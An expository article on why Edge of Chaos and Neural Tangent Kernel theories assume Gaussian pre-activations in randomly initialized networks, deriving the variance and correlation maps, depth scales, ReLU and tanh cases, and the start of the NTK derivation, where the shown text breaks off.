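# Gaussian pre-activations at initialization: why the Neural Tangent Kernel and Edge of Chaos theories assume them, and when the assumption holds

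## Untrained networks and the Gaussian hypothesis

An artificial neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, which training tunes until the function fits a set of examples. In practice, a program sets the parameters before training by drawing each one at random from a simple probability distribution. This draw is the network's initialization. The Gaussian hypothesis is the assumption that, at initialization, the weighted sum entering a neuron (the neuron's pre-activation) has a Gaussian, or normal, distribution over the random draw of the parameters.

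According to *Gaussian Pre-Activations in Neural Networks* (Wolinski and Arbel, 2022), two theories of deep learning depend on the assumption that pre-activations are Gaussian at initialization. The Edge of Chaos theory predicts which initial parameter variances keep the differences between inputs from vanishing over many layers. The Neural Tangent Kernel theory describes how gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the outputs of a very wide network.

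Hanin (2021), in *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes*, gives two reasons to study random networks, even though they compute nothing useful. First, most training methods in use are variants of gradient descent from a random start, so a random network is the initial condition of training. Second, in some regimes the parameters move so little during training that the network's statistics at initialization largely determine its later behaviour.

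### Layers, weights and the random draw

A fully connected network passes an input x, such as the list of pixel values of an image, through a series of layers. The number of layers is the depth L, and the number of neurons in a hidden layer is its width n. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of all the values in the layer before, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function φ, the activation function. Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023), in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, call the value before φ the pre-activation and the value after it the post-activation. In symbols, neuron i of layer ℓ+1 has the pre-activation

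z_i^(ℓ+1)(x) = Σ_j W_ij φ(z_j^(ℓ)(x)) + b_i,

where j runs over the n neurons of layer ℓ, W_ij is the weight from neuron j to neuron i, and b_i is the bias. In the first layer the coordinates of x take the place of the φ terms. The output layer usually has no activation function, so the output of the network is itself a pre-activation.

Two activation functions serve as examples throughout. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), φ(z) = max(0, z), leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The hyperbolic tangent (tanh) is nearly the identity close to zero and flattens out toward −1 and 1.

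At initialization, all weights and biases are independent random numbers with mean zero. The weights have variance σ_w²/n, except in the first layer, where they have variance σ_w²/n_0 and n_0 is the number of input coordinates. The biases have variance σ_b². Both weights and biases are Gaussian unless stated otherwise.

Under the Gaussian hypothesis, only the parameters are random. The inputs are fixed, and the data need not be Gaussian or random at all. For example, one could feed the same photograph to a network ten thousand times, redrawing the parameters each time, and record the pre-activation of the same neuron. The hypothesis is that these values follow a Gaussian distribution. It applies only before training, because trained weights depend on the data and on one another.

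This histogram is easy to confuse with a second one, which shows the pre-activations of all the neurons in a layer of one wide network. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) looked at the second kind in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, the paper that began the Edge of Chaos theory. The two histograms can differ at finite width, but they have the same shape at infinite width because the neurons of a layer are then independent copies of one another.

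### Why the weight variance shrinks with the width

The factor 1/n keeps the pre-activations at a usable size, as a short calculation shows. Write v for the variance of a single weight. The pre-activation has mean zero, so its variance is the mean of its square, and squaring the sum gives one term for every pair of neurons j and k in the layer below:

Var(z_i^(ℓ+1)) = Σ_j Σ_k E[W_ij W_ik] E[φ(z_j^(ℓ)) φ(z_k^(ℓ))] + σ_b².

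The weights are independent of each other and have mean zero, so E[W_ij W_ik] is zero unless j = k, when it equals v. Only n terms remain, and because all neurons of a layer have the same distribution, those terms are equal:

Var(z_i^(ℓ+1)) = n v E[φ(z^(ℓ))²] + σ_b².

If the weight variance v is constant, the pre-activation variance grows in proportion to the width n. In a layer of 1000 neurons with v = 1 and a mean squared post-activation of one half, a typical pre-activation would be about 22 in size. The slope of tanh is practically zero there, so almost no gradient would pass through. With v = 1/n², the contribution of the weights would vanish as the layer widened. Setting v = σ_w²/n cancels the width and leaves a pre-activation variance of σ_w² E[φ²] + σ_b².

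The constant σ_w² matters too, because its effect compounds over the layers. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, calculated this effect for ReLU with zero biases. ReLU zeroes the negative half of a pre-activation distributed symmetrically around zero, so E[φ(z)²] is half the variance of z. Each layer therefore multiplies the variance by σ_w²/2, and σ_w² = 2 keeps it constant. With σ_w² = 1, the value suited to a linear network, thirty layers would shrink the variance to about a billionth of its original value. In their experiments, a 30-layer ReLU network learned with σ_w² = 2 but stalled completely with the older scaling.

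Nothing in these calculations is Gaussian. They yield the size of a pre-activation and leave the shape of its distribution open.

### Gaussian variables and Gaussian processes

A Gaussian variable with mean zero and variance q has a bell-shaped density proportional to exp(−z²/(2q)). Several variables are jointly Gaussian when every weighted sum of them is Gaussian, which is a stronger condition than each variable being Gaussian. For example, suppose u is Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1, and an independent fair coin toss determines whether v equals u or −u. Then v is also Gaussian, and u and v have zero covariance. But u + v is exactly zero half the time, which is impossible for a Gaussian variable with positive variance, so u and v are not jointly Gaussian. They are also not independent, because they always have the same magnitude. Zero covariance does imply independence when variables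 are jointly Gaussian.

A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. It is centred if its mean is zero at every input. The covariance kernel of a Gaussian process gives the covariance between its values at any two inputs x and x′. If the process is centred, this kernel determines its entire distribution.

### The hypothesis in three parts

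For a given layer ℓ and any finite set of m inputs, the Gaussian hypothesis combines three claims:

- One neuron, one input: the pre-activation z_i^(ℓ)(x) is Gaussian with mean zero.
- One neuron, several inputs: the values z_i^(ℓ)(x_1), …, z_i^(ℓ)(x_m) are jointly Gaussian. Their covariances are the entries K_ℓ(x_a, x_b) of the kernel.
- Several neurons: the pre-activations of different neurons are independent of one another.

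Together these make each neuron of the layer an independent draw from the same centred Gaussian process.

The independence of neurons may seem to need no assumption, given that every neuron has its own weights. Hanin points out that Radford Neal, whose thesis in the 1990s began this line of research, made exactly that slip. Different neurons are uncorrelated at every width, by the calculation above, but they all read the same values from the layer below. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, writes out what follows for Gaussian weights. Once the values in layer ℓ are known, each pre-activation of layer ℓ+1 is a sum of independent Gaussian terms. It is therefore exactly Gaussian, and independent of its neighbours, with variance

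Q = σ_w² (1/n) Σ_j φ(z_j^(ℓ))² + σ_b².

This conditional variance is random because it depends on the parameters of the earlier layers, and all neurons in layer ℓ+1 share it. A draw that makes Q large gives all of their pre-activations a large variance. A pre-activation of large magnitude in one neuron is therefore evidence that the others are also large in magnitude, though it carries no information about their signs. The same randomness makes each neuron's distribution over many draws a mixture of Gaussians with different variances, which is not Gaussian.

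The difficulty does not arise in the first layer, because its input is fixed rather than produced by a random layer below. With Gaussian weights and biases, all three claims hold exactly there at every width, as *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (2026) also states. From the second layer on, the hypothesis is generally an approximation, and its accuracy depends on how much Q varies.

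### From a whole layer to one small matrix

The Gaussian hypothesis makes a layer much simpler to describe. A layer of 1000 neurons responding to two inputs has 2000 random pre-activations, and their joint distribution could in principle take almost any form. Under the hypothesis, three numbers describe it: the variance for each input and the covariance between them. For m inputs, a symmetric m × m matrix is enough, whatever the width. Questions about the network then become questions about that matrix. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), for example, proving that an infinitely wide network has independent outputs at two inputs only requires showing that their covariance is zero.

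What makes this a theory of deep networks is a rule that produces the matrix of one layer from the matrix of the layer before. Its derivation repeats the variance calculation with two inputs in place of one. The cross terms drop out again, and the result is

E[z_i^(ℓ+1)(x) z_i^(ℓ+1)(x′)] = σ_w² E[φ(z^(ℓ)(x)) φ(z^(ℓ)(x′))] + σ_b².

Up to this point the formula is exact at every width. The hypothesis enters in the evaluation of the right-hand side, where it allows a pair of Gaussian variables to stand in for the two pre-activations:

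K_{ℓ+1}(x, x′) = σ_w² E[φ(u) φ(v)] + σ_b².

Here u and v are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, variances K_ℓ(x, x) and K_ℓ(x′, x′), and covariance K_ℓ(x, x′). The recursion starts from the first layer's K_1(x, x′) = σ_w² (x·x′)/n_0 + σ_b², where x·x′ is the inner product of the inputs.

Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, derived this recursion for infinitely wide networks and noted that it matches the one already in use in the Edge of Chaos work. Each step needs only three entries of the old kernel, so they could tabulate the Gaussian average once for a given φ and look it up for every pair of inputs and every layer. For ReLU the average has a closed form. If θ is the angle whose cosine is the correlation between u and v, then

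E[φ(u) φ(v)] = √(K_ℓ(x, x) K_ℓ(x′, x′)) · [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / 2π.

For example, if σ_w² = 2 and σ_b² = 0, and two inputs have first-layer pre-activations with variance 1 and covariance 0, the variance remains 1 in all later layers. The covariance rises to 0.32 in the second layer, 0.49 in the third and 0.60 in the fourth, so the pre-activations of the two inputs become more similar with depth. A pocket calculator is enough to compute these predictions, even though the network may have millions of random weights.

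### Why the recursion needs the hypothesis

The rule computes the next covariance from an average of φ(u)φ(v). For most activation functions, the variances and covariance of u and v do not determine that average unless the shape of their joint distribution is also known, such as a Gaussian.

Even for a single input, the mean and variance of a pre-activation don't determine the variance in the next layer. Consider three distributions for a pre-activation z, all with mean 0 and variance 1. If z is Gaussian, the mean of tanh²(z) is 0.39. If z is 1 or −1 with equal probability, it is 0.58. If z is zero three quarters of the time and otherwise 2 or −2 with equal probability, it is 0.23. The next layer's variance would differ accordingly, and its distribution would have a new shape, which would affect the layer after that. Wolinski and Arbel describe the true recursion as one that carries the whole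 distribution from layer to layer. They mention one explicit method for tracking it, which covers only ReLU and linear networks and produces special functions that are hard to handle numerically.

Some cases do not need the Gaussian assumption. In a linear network, where φ(z) = z, the average is the covariance, and *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021) shows that with zero biases each layer multiplies it by σ_w² at any width. For ReLU with one input, the symmetry argument of He and colleagues is sufficient, but it does not extend to two inputs. In the coin-toss example, u and v are both Gaussian and have zero covariance, yet the mean of φ(u)φ(v) for ReLU is 0.25, compared with 0.16 for two independent Gaussians. Knowing that the pre-activations are Gaussian for each input separately is therefore not enough to compute how a network changes the similarity of two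 inputs, because the calculation uses their joint distribution.

Researchers differ in how explicitly they state the Gaussian assumption. Poole and colleagues present the Gaussian distribution as a consequence of summing many uncorrelated terms in a wide layer. *Critical initialization destabilizes higher input derivatives in wide scalar-input networks* (2026) lists joint Gaussianity as a numbered assumption, supports it with a limit theorem for each fixed depth, and treats its accuracy at the widths actually used as a separate empirical question.

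That separation is needed because the proofs and the experiments appear to conflict. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018) proved in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* that under broad conditions deep random networks converge to Gaussian processes as their layers widen, and Hanin proved it for more general weights and activation functions. But Wolinski and Arbel drew the parameters of finite networks 10,000 times and ran a standard statistical test on the pre-activations. The test rejected the Gaussian distribution for tanh at width 10 and for ReLU at widths 10, 100 and 1000.

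## How the Edge of Chaos is derived from Gaussian pre-activations

Real pre-activations fail a test for the Gaussian distribution, but whether this matters depends on what a theory uses that distribution for. The Edge of Chaos theory is about whether the pre-activations of two inputs to the same untrained network still reflect how similar the inputs were after many layers. Poole and colleagues reduced this problem to two functions, one for the variance of a pre-activation and one for the correlation between the two inputs' pre-activations. *Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) used these functions to calculate how many layers the correlation takes to settle, and extended the method to gradients.

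Schoenholz and colleagues state the Gaussian hypothesis in one sentence. They replace each pre-activation with a Gaussian variable of the same mean and variance, and assume this replacement holds for the rest of the paper. They call it the mean-field approximation, after a method in physics that replaces the combined effect of many particles with an average.

### The variance map

Consider one input, and let q_ℓ be the variance of its pre-activations in layer ℓ. The earlier variance calculation gives

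q_{ℓ+1} = σ_w² E[φ(z^(ℓ))²] + σ_b². *(exact at every width)*

If z^(ℓ) is Gaussian, it behaves like √q_ℓ g, where g is a standard Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1. The number q_ℓ then determines the average:

q_{ℓ+1} = V(q_ℓ), with V(q) = σ_w² E[φ(√q g)²] + σ_b². *(Gaussian hypothesis: one neuron, one input)*

The function V is the variance map. Poole and colleagues derive it using more of the hypothesis. They define q as the mean square of all the pre-activations in one layer of one fixed network. In a wide layer, q is close to the conditional variance Q, which contains the average of φ(z_j)² over the neurons of the layer below. They replace that average with the Gaussian average in V.

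This step requires the neurons to be nearly independent as well as Gaussian. If all the neurons in a layer shared a random scale, averaging over them would not remove the randomness of that scale. Poole and colleagues call the assumption self-averaging, a term from statistical physics. It means that the two histograms described earlier match.

Applying V repeatedly gives the variance at any depth. A fixed point is a variance q* that stays the same from one layer to the next, so V(q*) = q*. For tanh with zero biases and σ_w² below 1, the only fixed point is zero, so the variance shrinks toward zero with depth for every input. With σ_w² above 1, the variance moves away from zero and toward a second, positive fixed point. If the biases have positive variance, the only fixed point is positive. Poole and colleagues found that the variance often comes close to its fixed point within four layers.

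### The correlation map and its slope

Now send a second input through the same network, and let c_ℓ be the correlation between the two pre-activations of a neuron in layer ℓ. In general, the next correlation depends on c_ℓ and on the variances of both inputs. Poole and colleagues simplify this by assuming that both variances have already reached q*. The covariance recursion, divided by q*, then becomes a function of one variable:

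c_{ℓ+1} = C(c_ℓ), with C(c) = (σ_w² E[φ(u) φ(v)] + σ_b²) / q*. *(Gaussian hypothesis: one neuron, two inputs)*

Here u = √q* g₁ and v = √q* (c g₁ + √(1−c²) g₂), where g₁ and g₂ are independent standard Gaussians. Thus u and v are jointly Gaussian, each with variance q*, and have correlation c. Joint Gaussianity is the part of the hypothesis that the correlation map requires.

The value c = 1 is always a fixed point of C because two identical inputs produce identical pre-activations in every layer, even if those pre-activations are not Gaussian. Whether two nearly identical inputs become more or less similar depends on the slope of C at c = 1.

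To find the slope, differentiate φ(v) with respect to c. This produces the factor √q* (g₁ − c g₂/√(1−c²)) inside the average. The identity E[g F(g)] = E[F′(g)], which follows from integration by parts, removes the loose g₁ and g₂. It generates two terms containing φ″, which cancel, and leaves

C′(c) = σ_w² E[φ′(u) φ′(v)]. *(Gaussian hypothesis, used again in the identity)*

Among all distributions, only the standard Gaussian satisfies that identity for every smooth F. The hypothesis therefore enters the derivation twice, first in the formula for C and then in the simplification of its slope. At c = 1 the variables u and v coincide, and the slope is

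χ₁ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* g)²].

A second derivation shows more directly what χ₁ measures. The mean squared distance between the two pre-activations u and v is d² = E[(u − v)²] = 2q*(1 − c). The biases cancel in the difference, so the squared distance in the next layer is σ_w² E[(φ(u) − φ(v))²]. When this distance is small, it is approximately σ_w² E[φ′(u)² (u − v)²].

The correlation between u and u − v is √((1−c)/2), which tends to zero as the inputs approach each other. For jointly Gaussian variables, zero correlation means independence, so the average splits into a product and the new squared distance is χ₁ d². If the pre-activations were not jointly Gaussian, a large difference u − v could tend to coincide with a large u, where tanh is flat, and the product formula would fail.

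### Order, chaos and the line between them

Each layer multiplies a small squared distance by χ₁, which gives three cases.

- Ordered phase, χ₁ < 1: nearby inputs move together, and the correlation of every pair tends to 1.
- Chaotic phase, χ₁ > 1: nearby inputs move apart, and correlations tend to a fixed point c* below 1.
- Edge of Chaos, χ₁ = 1: small distances neither grow nor shrink, to first approximation.

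The names come from dynamical systems, where chaos means that trajectories that start almost at the same point separate exponentially. Poole and colleagues call the chaos in a network transient because the network has a finite number of layers. In the chaotic phase of a tanh network, the biases shared by both inputs make their pre-activations more alike, while large weights combined with the nonlinearity make them less alike. The balance between these effects determines c*, which falls from 1 toward 0 as σ_w² increases at a fixed σ_b².

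Neither phase preserves the similarity between inputs. In the ordered phase, a photograph of a cat ends up indistinguishable from a photograph of a ship. In the chaotic phase, two almost identical photographs of the cat end up as different from each other as the cat and the ship. Deep in the network, every pair has nearly the same correlation c*, whatever its correlation at the start.

Caesar gives a convenient way to locate the boundary. Choose a value for q*, then solve χ₁ = 1 for the weight variance and V(q*) = q* for the bias variance:

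σ_w² = 1 / E[φ′(√q* g)²], σ_b² = q* − σ_w² E[φ(√q* g)²]. *(Gaussian hypothesis)*

For tanh and q* = 0.303, the two averages are 0.684 and 0.199. The formulas then give σ_w² = 1.46 and σ_b² = 0.013, the values that Wolinski and Arbel use for their tanh networks. Varying q* gives a line in the plane of σ_w² and σ_b² that starts at σ_w² = 1 and σ_b² = 0, where q* is zero and the network is effectively linear. These results assume infinite width. Caesar calculates that the boundary lies at a slightly larger weight variance in a typical network of finite width.

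### How quickly a correlation settles

The slope of the correlation map also determines how quickly the network loses the original similarity. Let ε_ℓ be the distance between c_ℓ and the fixed point c*. When ε_ℓ is small, a straight line with slope C′(c*) approximates the map, so

ε_{ℓ+1} ≈ C′(c*) ε_ℓ, and therefore ε_ℓ shrinks in proportion to e^(−ℓ/ξ_c), with ξ_c = −1 / ln C′(c*).

Schoenholz and colleagues introduced the depth scale ξ_c, the number of layers over which the correlation's distance from c* shrinks by a factor of e. In the ordered phase, c* is 1, so C′(c*) is χ₁ and ξ_c = −1/ln χ₁. In the chaotic phase, c* is the lower fixed point, where the slope C′(c*) is below 1 even though χ₁ is above 1.

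Three tanh networks with the same limiting variance, q* ≈ 0.30, show the range:

| σ_w² | σ_b² | χ₁ | Limit c* | Depth scale ξ_c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 0.065 | 0.82 | 1 | 5 layers |
| 1.46 | 0.013 | 1.00 | 1 | infinite |
| 1.53 | 0 | 1.04 | 0 | 49 layers |

The infinite depth scale on the boundary doesn't mean that the network preserves correlations forever. It means that the loss is slower than exponential. On the boundary the linear term leaves 1 − c unchanged, and the curvature of the map takes over. For a smooth activation function, Caesar writes the next term as

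ε_{ℓ+1} = ε_ℓ − κ ε_ℓ², with κ = ½ σ_w² q* E[φ″(√q* g)²].

The solution approaches 1/(κℓ), whatever the starting value. At the tanh point above, κ is about 0.07. Wolinski and Arbel conclude that some loss of information seems unavoidable in very deep networks, even with the best choice of variances.

Schoenholz and colleagues checked their depth-scale formulas by iterating the maps V and C for many values of σ_w² and σ_b², starting from a variance of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.6. They fitted exponentials to the results, and the fitted scales agreed well with the predicted ones. This confirms the expansion around the fixed point but does not test the Gaussian hypothesis, because the maps rely on that hypothesis too.

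### Why the same factor governs gradients

Gradient descent needs the derivative of the training error with respect to every parameter. Backpropagation, the usual method for computing these derivatives, starts at the output and works down through the layers. Let δ_i^(ℓ) be the derivative of the error with respect to the pre-activation z_i^(ℓ). The chain rule gives

δ_i^(ℓ) = φ′(z_i^(ℓ)) Σ_j W_ji δ_j^(ℓ+1), *(exact at every width)*

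where W_ji is the weight from neuron i of layer ℓ to neuron j of layer ℓ+1. Square both sides and average. If the weights are independent of the δ values above them, the cross terms drop out as they did in the forward calculation. The n remaining terms each carry the weight variance σ_w²/n, and the result is

E[(δ^(ℓ))²] = σ_w² E[φ′(z^(ℓ))²] E[(δ^(ℓ+1))²] = χ₁ E[(δ^(ℓ+1))²]. *(Gaussian hypothesis, plus independent backward weights)*

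The second equality uses the Gaussian hypothesis to evaluate E[φ′(z)²] and assumes the variance has reached q*. The hypothesis applies only to the pre-activations. Schoenholz and colleagues point out that the δ values are typically not Gaussian, even in very wide networks.

Schoenholz and colleagues make a separate approximation when they treat the weights in the backward pass as independent of those in the forward pass. This is false because both passes use the same weights, so δ^(ℓ+1) depends, through the pre-activations of layer ℓ+1, on the weights that carry the gradient back to layer ℓ. In their simulations of untrained networks, the gradients followed the predicted rate closely except near the boundary, where the researchers attribute the deviations mainly to finite size.

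The factor is shared because a small change in a layer's pre-activations passes upward through the slopes φ′ and a weight matrix, while the gradient passes downward through the same slopes and the transpose of that matrix. Caesar shows that if the gradient at the output has a random direction, its squared length has exactly the same distribution as the squared distance between two nearby inputs, even without fresh weights or infinite width.

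For the tanh networks in the table, backpropagating through 100 layers multiplies the mean squared gradient by about 3 × 10⁻⁹ when χ₁ = 0.82 and by about 70 when χ₁ = 1.04. On the boundary, it stays about the same size. Gradients therefore vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic phase, and both problems have long been known to make deep networks hard to train.

The depth scale ξ_c also has a counterpart for gradients. Each layer multiplies the covariance between the gradients for two different inputs by σ_w² E[φ′(u) φ′(v)], which equals C′(c*) once the correlation has settled. In the zero-bias network in the table, each layer multiplies the squared gradient for one input by 1.04 but the covariance between two inputs' gradients by 0.98, so the gradients grow while their covariance shrinks. Schoenholz and colleagues inferred that a network can train only if its depth is not much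 larger than ξ_c, and tested this by training networks.

### ReLU: what symmetry gives and what it does not

ReLU separates the conclusions that need Gaussian pre-activations from those that do not. Reversing the signs of all the weights and biases entering a neuron reverses the sign of its pre-activation. If the weight and bias distributions are symmetric around zero, both versions of the neuron are equally likely, so the pre-activation has a symmetric distribution at every width. By the argument of He and colleagues, the variance map is then

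V(q) = σ_w² q/2 + σ_b². *(exact at every width, given symmetry)*

Their condition σ_w² = 2 for zero biases therefore also holds for narrow networks and for uniformly distributed weights. Wolinski and Arbel make the same distinction in a comparison of initialization methods. They list no assumption for the method of He and colleagues, but for the Edge of Chaos they list the assumptions that the pre-activations for two inputs are Gaussian and that both have the same constant variance.

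Symmetry also determines χ₁ for ReLU. The sign reversal changes the signs of both z and z − z′ but leaves (z − z′)² unchanged. For two nearby inputs, positive pre-activations therefore account for half of the mean squared distance, and each layer multiplies that distance by σ_w²/2. So the critical value σ_w² = 2 holds without the Gaussian hypothesis, at least for averages over many networks.

The path of the correlation does not follow from symmetry. With σ_w² = 2, σ_b² = 0 and jointly Gaussian pre-activations, the closed form given earlier turns into the correlation map

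C(c) = [√(1−c²) + c(π − arccos c)] / π. *(Gaussian hypothesis: one neuron, two inputs)*

Starting from correlation 0, the correlation map gives 0.60 by the fourth layer, as computed earlier, and 0.85 by the tenth. The coin-toss pair also starts at correlation 0, but it is not jointly Gaussian, so the next layer would raise its correlation to 0.5 instead of 0.32.

The tanh network with σ_w² = 1.46 and σ_b² = 0.013 is also on the boundary, but its correlations grow much more slowly. Starting from 0, the correlation between two inputs reaches only 0.04 in the second layer, 0.12 in the fourth and 0.30 in the tenth. The ReLU correlation map has slope (π − arccos c)/π, which rises from one half at c = 0 to 1 at c = 1. The slope of the tanh map stays between about 0.94 and 1 over the same range, so the correlation moves toward the fixed point in much smaller steps.

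The difference persists close to c = 1. Because ReLU has a kink, its expansion has a term of order ε^(3/2) instead of a quadratic term, so 1 − c falls like 9π²/(2ℓ²) rather than 1/(κℓ). After 100 layers, 1 − c is about 0.004 for ReLU and 0.13 for tanh. Two networks can therefore both satisfy χ₁ = 1 and still differ greatly in how much information they retain about the inputs' original similarity.

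For tanh, symmetry alone does not determine χ₁. The two non-Gaussian distributions from the earlier tanh example, rescaled to variance 0.303, both move χ₁ away from 1 at σ_w² = 1.46. It would be 0.82 with the two-valued distribution, so small distances would shrink, and 1.14 with the distribution that is zero three quarters of the time, so they would grow. The location of the tanh boundary therefore depends on the distribution's shape as well as its variance, although these two distributions are much further from Gaussian than anything a wide network produces.

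The covariance calculation also has uses outside training. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* uses it to show that, with zero biases and a weight variance that keeps q constant, correlations fall to zero with depth exactly when φ is nonlinear and has mean zero under a standard Gaussian. Tanh meets both conditions, but ReLU fails the second because its mean is positive. The paper proposes networks that meet these conditions as a baseline for the conjecture, which holds roughly that if a random circuit has an extremely unlikely property, there is a short explanation for it that can be checked efficiently.

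### The assumption of a single limiting variance

The correlation map C has one variable only because both inputs have the same variance q*. *Deep Neural Network Initialization with Sparsity Inducing Activations* (Price, Daultry Ball and colleagues, 2024) describes a single nonzero fixed point for the variance as essential to the theory. The variance must also reach that fixed point well before the correlation settles.

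The speed depends on the slope of the variance map. Schoenholz and colleagues derive it with the same Gaussian identity as before:

V′(q*) = χ₁ + σ_w² E[φ(√q* g) φ″(√q* g)]. *(Gaussian hypothesis)*

For tanh, φ and φ″ have opposite signs, so the second term is negative and the variance settles faster than the correlation. At σ_w² = 1.46 and σ_b² = 0.013, the slope V′(q*) is 0.66, so a deviation from q* shrinks by about a third in each layer, while the depth scale of the correlation is infinite. The argument weakens toward the end of the line at σ_w² = 1 and σ_b² = 0, where the second term vanishes and the variance also settles slowly.

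ReLU has no single limiting variance when σ_w² = 2. With zero biases, V(q) = q, so every variance is a fixed point. If σ_b² is positive, the variance grows by σ_b² in each layer. Schoenholz and colleagues therefore exclude ReLU and other unbounded activation functions from their framework. With zero biases, the lack of a single limit does not matter, because scaling ReLU's input by a positive number scales its output by the same number, so the correlation map is the same for every pair of variances.

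Poole and colleagues claimed that the variance map is increasing and concave for every monotonic activation function. An increasing concave function that starts at or above zero can have at most one positive fixed point that attracts nearby values.

Wolinski and Arbel disproved this claim with the function

φ(x) = x exp((δ/ω) sin(ω ln|x|)), with 0 < δ ≤ 1 and ω > 0.

The slope of φ is the exponential factor times 1 + δ cos(ω ln|x|), which is never negative, so φ is increasing. Its graph follows the line y = x with ripples that widen in proportion to x. If a = e^(2π/ω), then φ(ax) = aφ(x), so the graph looks the same after magnification by a.

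The infinitely many fixed points follow from this self-similarity. At a fixed point, the ratio V(q)/q is 1. When σ_b² = 0, multiplying q by a² also multiplies V(q) by a², so the ratio doesn't change. With a suitable σ_w², the ratio oscillates around 1 as q increases, and each downward crossing of 1 is a stable fixed point. For ω = 6 and δ = 0.99, Wolinski and Arbel find stable variances near 0.8 and 6.5 and an unstable one near 2.3. The two stable values differ by a factor of about 8.1, which matches a². Two inputs whose variances start on opposite sides of 2.3 settle at different values.

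The counterexample refutes the general claim but does not apply to tanh. The ratio tanh(x)/x decreases as |x| grows, so V(q)/q decreases as q grows and can equal 1 at most once. Wolinski and Arbel construct the counterexample with the Gaussian variance map, so it does not challenge the Gaussian hypothesis. It shows that the limiting variance of a network with an increasing activation function can depend on the size of the input as well as on σ_w² and σ_b².

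Magnification by a factor of a leaves the slope φ′ of this function unchanged, so χ₁ has the same value at matching fixed points on every scale. In other cases χ₁ can differ between these fixed points, and then the size of an input determines whether small distances around it grow or shrink.

Price and colleagues found such a case while looking for activation functions that output mostly zeros, which can reduce computation. One of their functions is zero for small inputs, then rises or falls linearly, and becomes constant at a chosen height. They set the variances so that χ₁ = 1 at q* = 1. If the chosen height is too large, the variance map has a second stable fixed point at a larger variance, where χ₁ is well above 1. In 100-layer networks with 85 percent of outputs at zero, the average test accuracy on handwritten digits was 14 percent with a height of 1.53 and 93 percent with a height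 of 1.00.

The constant part of the function is necessary, however. Without it, φ″ is zero everywhere except at the kinks, where φ itself is zero. The second term in V′(q*) is then zero, so V′(q*) is exactly 1 on the boundary. Price and colleagues show that the variance map curves upward there, so variances below q* converge to it, but variances above it do not. In a network of finite width, random fluctuations soon push the variance above q*, after which it grows exponentially with depth.

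## How the Neural Tangent Kernel is derived from Gaussian pre-activations

The Edge of Chaos theory describes a network before training, so it can suggest whether training is likely to work but not what the network will learn. The Neural Tangent Kernel (NTK) theory predicts the outputs of a very wide network throughout training, using the same Gaussian averages. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced the kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. They proved that, for fully connected networks in the infinite-width limit, it does not depend on the random draw of the parameters and stays constant during training.

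### From gradient descent to a kernel

Consider a network with a single output f(x), parameters θ_p, and training inputs x_1, …, x_m with target values y_1, …, y_m. The squared loss is ½ Σ_a (f(x_a) − y_a)². Gradient flow is gradient descent in the limit of very small steps. Each parameter then changes continuously, at a rate equal to minus the derivative of the loss:

dθ_p/dt = −Σ_a (∂f(x_a)/∂θ_p) (f(x_a) − y_a).

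The output at an input x changes only because the parameters do, so the chain rule gives df(x)/dt = Σ_p (∂f(x)/∂θ_p)(dθ_p/dt). Substituting the first equation into this one yields

df(x)/dt = −Σ_a Θ(x, x_a) (f(x_a) − y_a), with Θ(x, x′) = Σ_p (∂f(x)/∂θ_p)(∂f(x′)/∂θ_p). *(exact at every width)*

The function Θ is the NTK, and Θ(x, x_a) measures how strongly correcting the error at x_a changes the output at x. If this value is zero, the error at x_a has no immediate effect on the output at x.

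This equation is hard to solve for an ordinary network because Θ depends on the parameters. It is random at initialization and changes as training proceeds. If Θ were known and constant, the equation would be linear. Its solution at the training inputs would be

f_t = y + e^(−Θt) (f_0 − y),

where f_t and y are lists of m numbers and Θ is an m × m matrix. The error then shrinks exponentially along each eigenvector of the matrix, at a rate equal to the eigenvalue. If all eigenvalues are positive, the network eventually fits the training data exactly. Jacot and colleagues proved that the limiting kernel has this property for distinct inputs of equal length, when the network has at least two layers and φ is not a polynomial.

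### Splitting the kernel by layer

The derivation must specify which parameters gradient descent adjusts. We write each weight as W_ij = σ_w ω_ij/√n and each bias as b_i = σ_b β_i, where ω_ij and β_i are standard Gaussians, and train ω and β. This leaves the distribution of the untrained network unchanged, but the derivative with respect to ω_ij now carries a factor 1/√n, which keeps the kernel finite as the width grows. For weights between hidden layers, this is equivalent to training W_ij directly with a learning rate proportional to 1/n.

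Jacot and colleagues computed the kernel by adding one layer at a time. If neuron i of layer ℓ+1 is treated as the output, its kernel is a sum over two groups of parameters.

The weights and the bias entering the neuron form one group. The derivative of z_i^(ℓ+1) with respect to ω_ij is σ_w φ(z_j^(ℓ))/√n, and the derivative with respect to β_i is σ_b. Their contribution to the kernel is therefore

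σ_w² (1/n) Σ_j φ(z_j^(ℓ)(x)) φ(z_j^(ℓ)(x′)) + σ_b². *(exact at every width)*

When x and x′ are the same input, this is the conditional variance Q. As the layer widens, the average over neurons approaches its expected value and the contribution approaches K_{ℓ+1}(x, x′).

The parameters of all earlier layers form the other group. They affect the neuron only through the pre-activations of layer ℓ, so the chain rule gives the contribution

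σ_w² (1/n) Σ_j Σ_k ω_ij ω_ik φ′(z_j^(ℓ)(x)) φ′(z_k^(ℓ)(x′)) Θ_jk(x, x′), *(exact at every width)*

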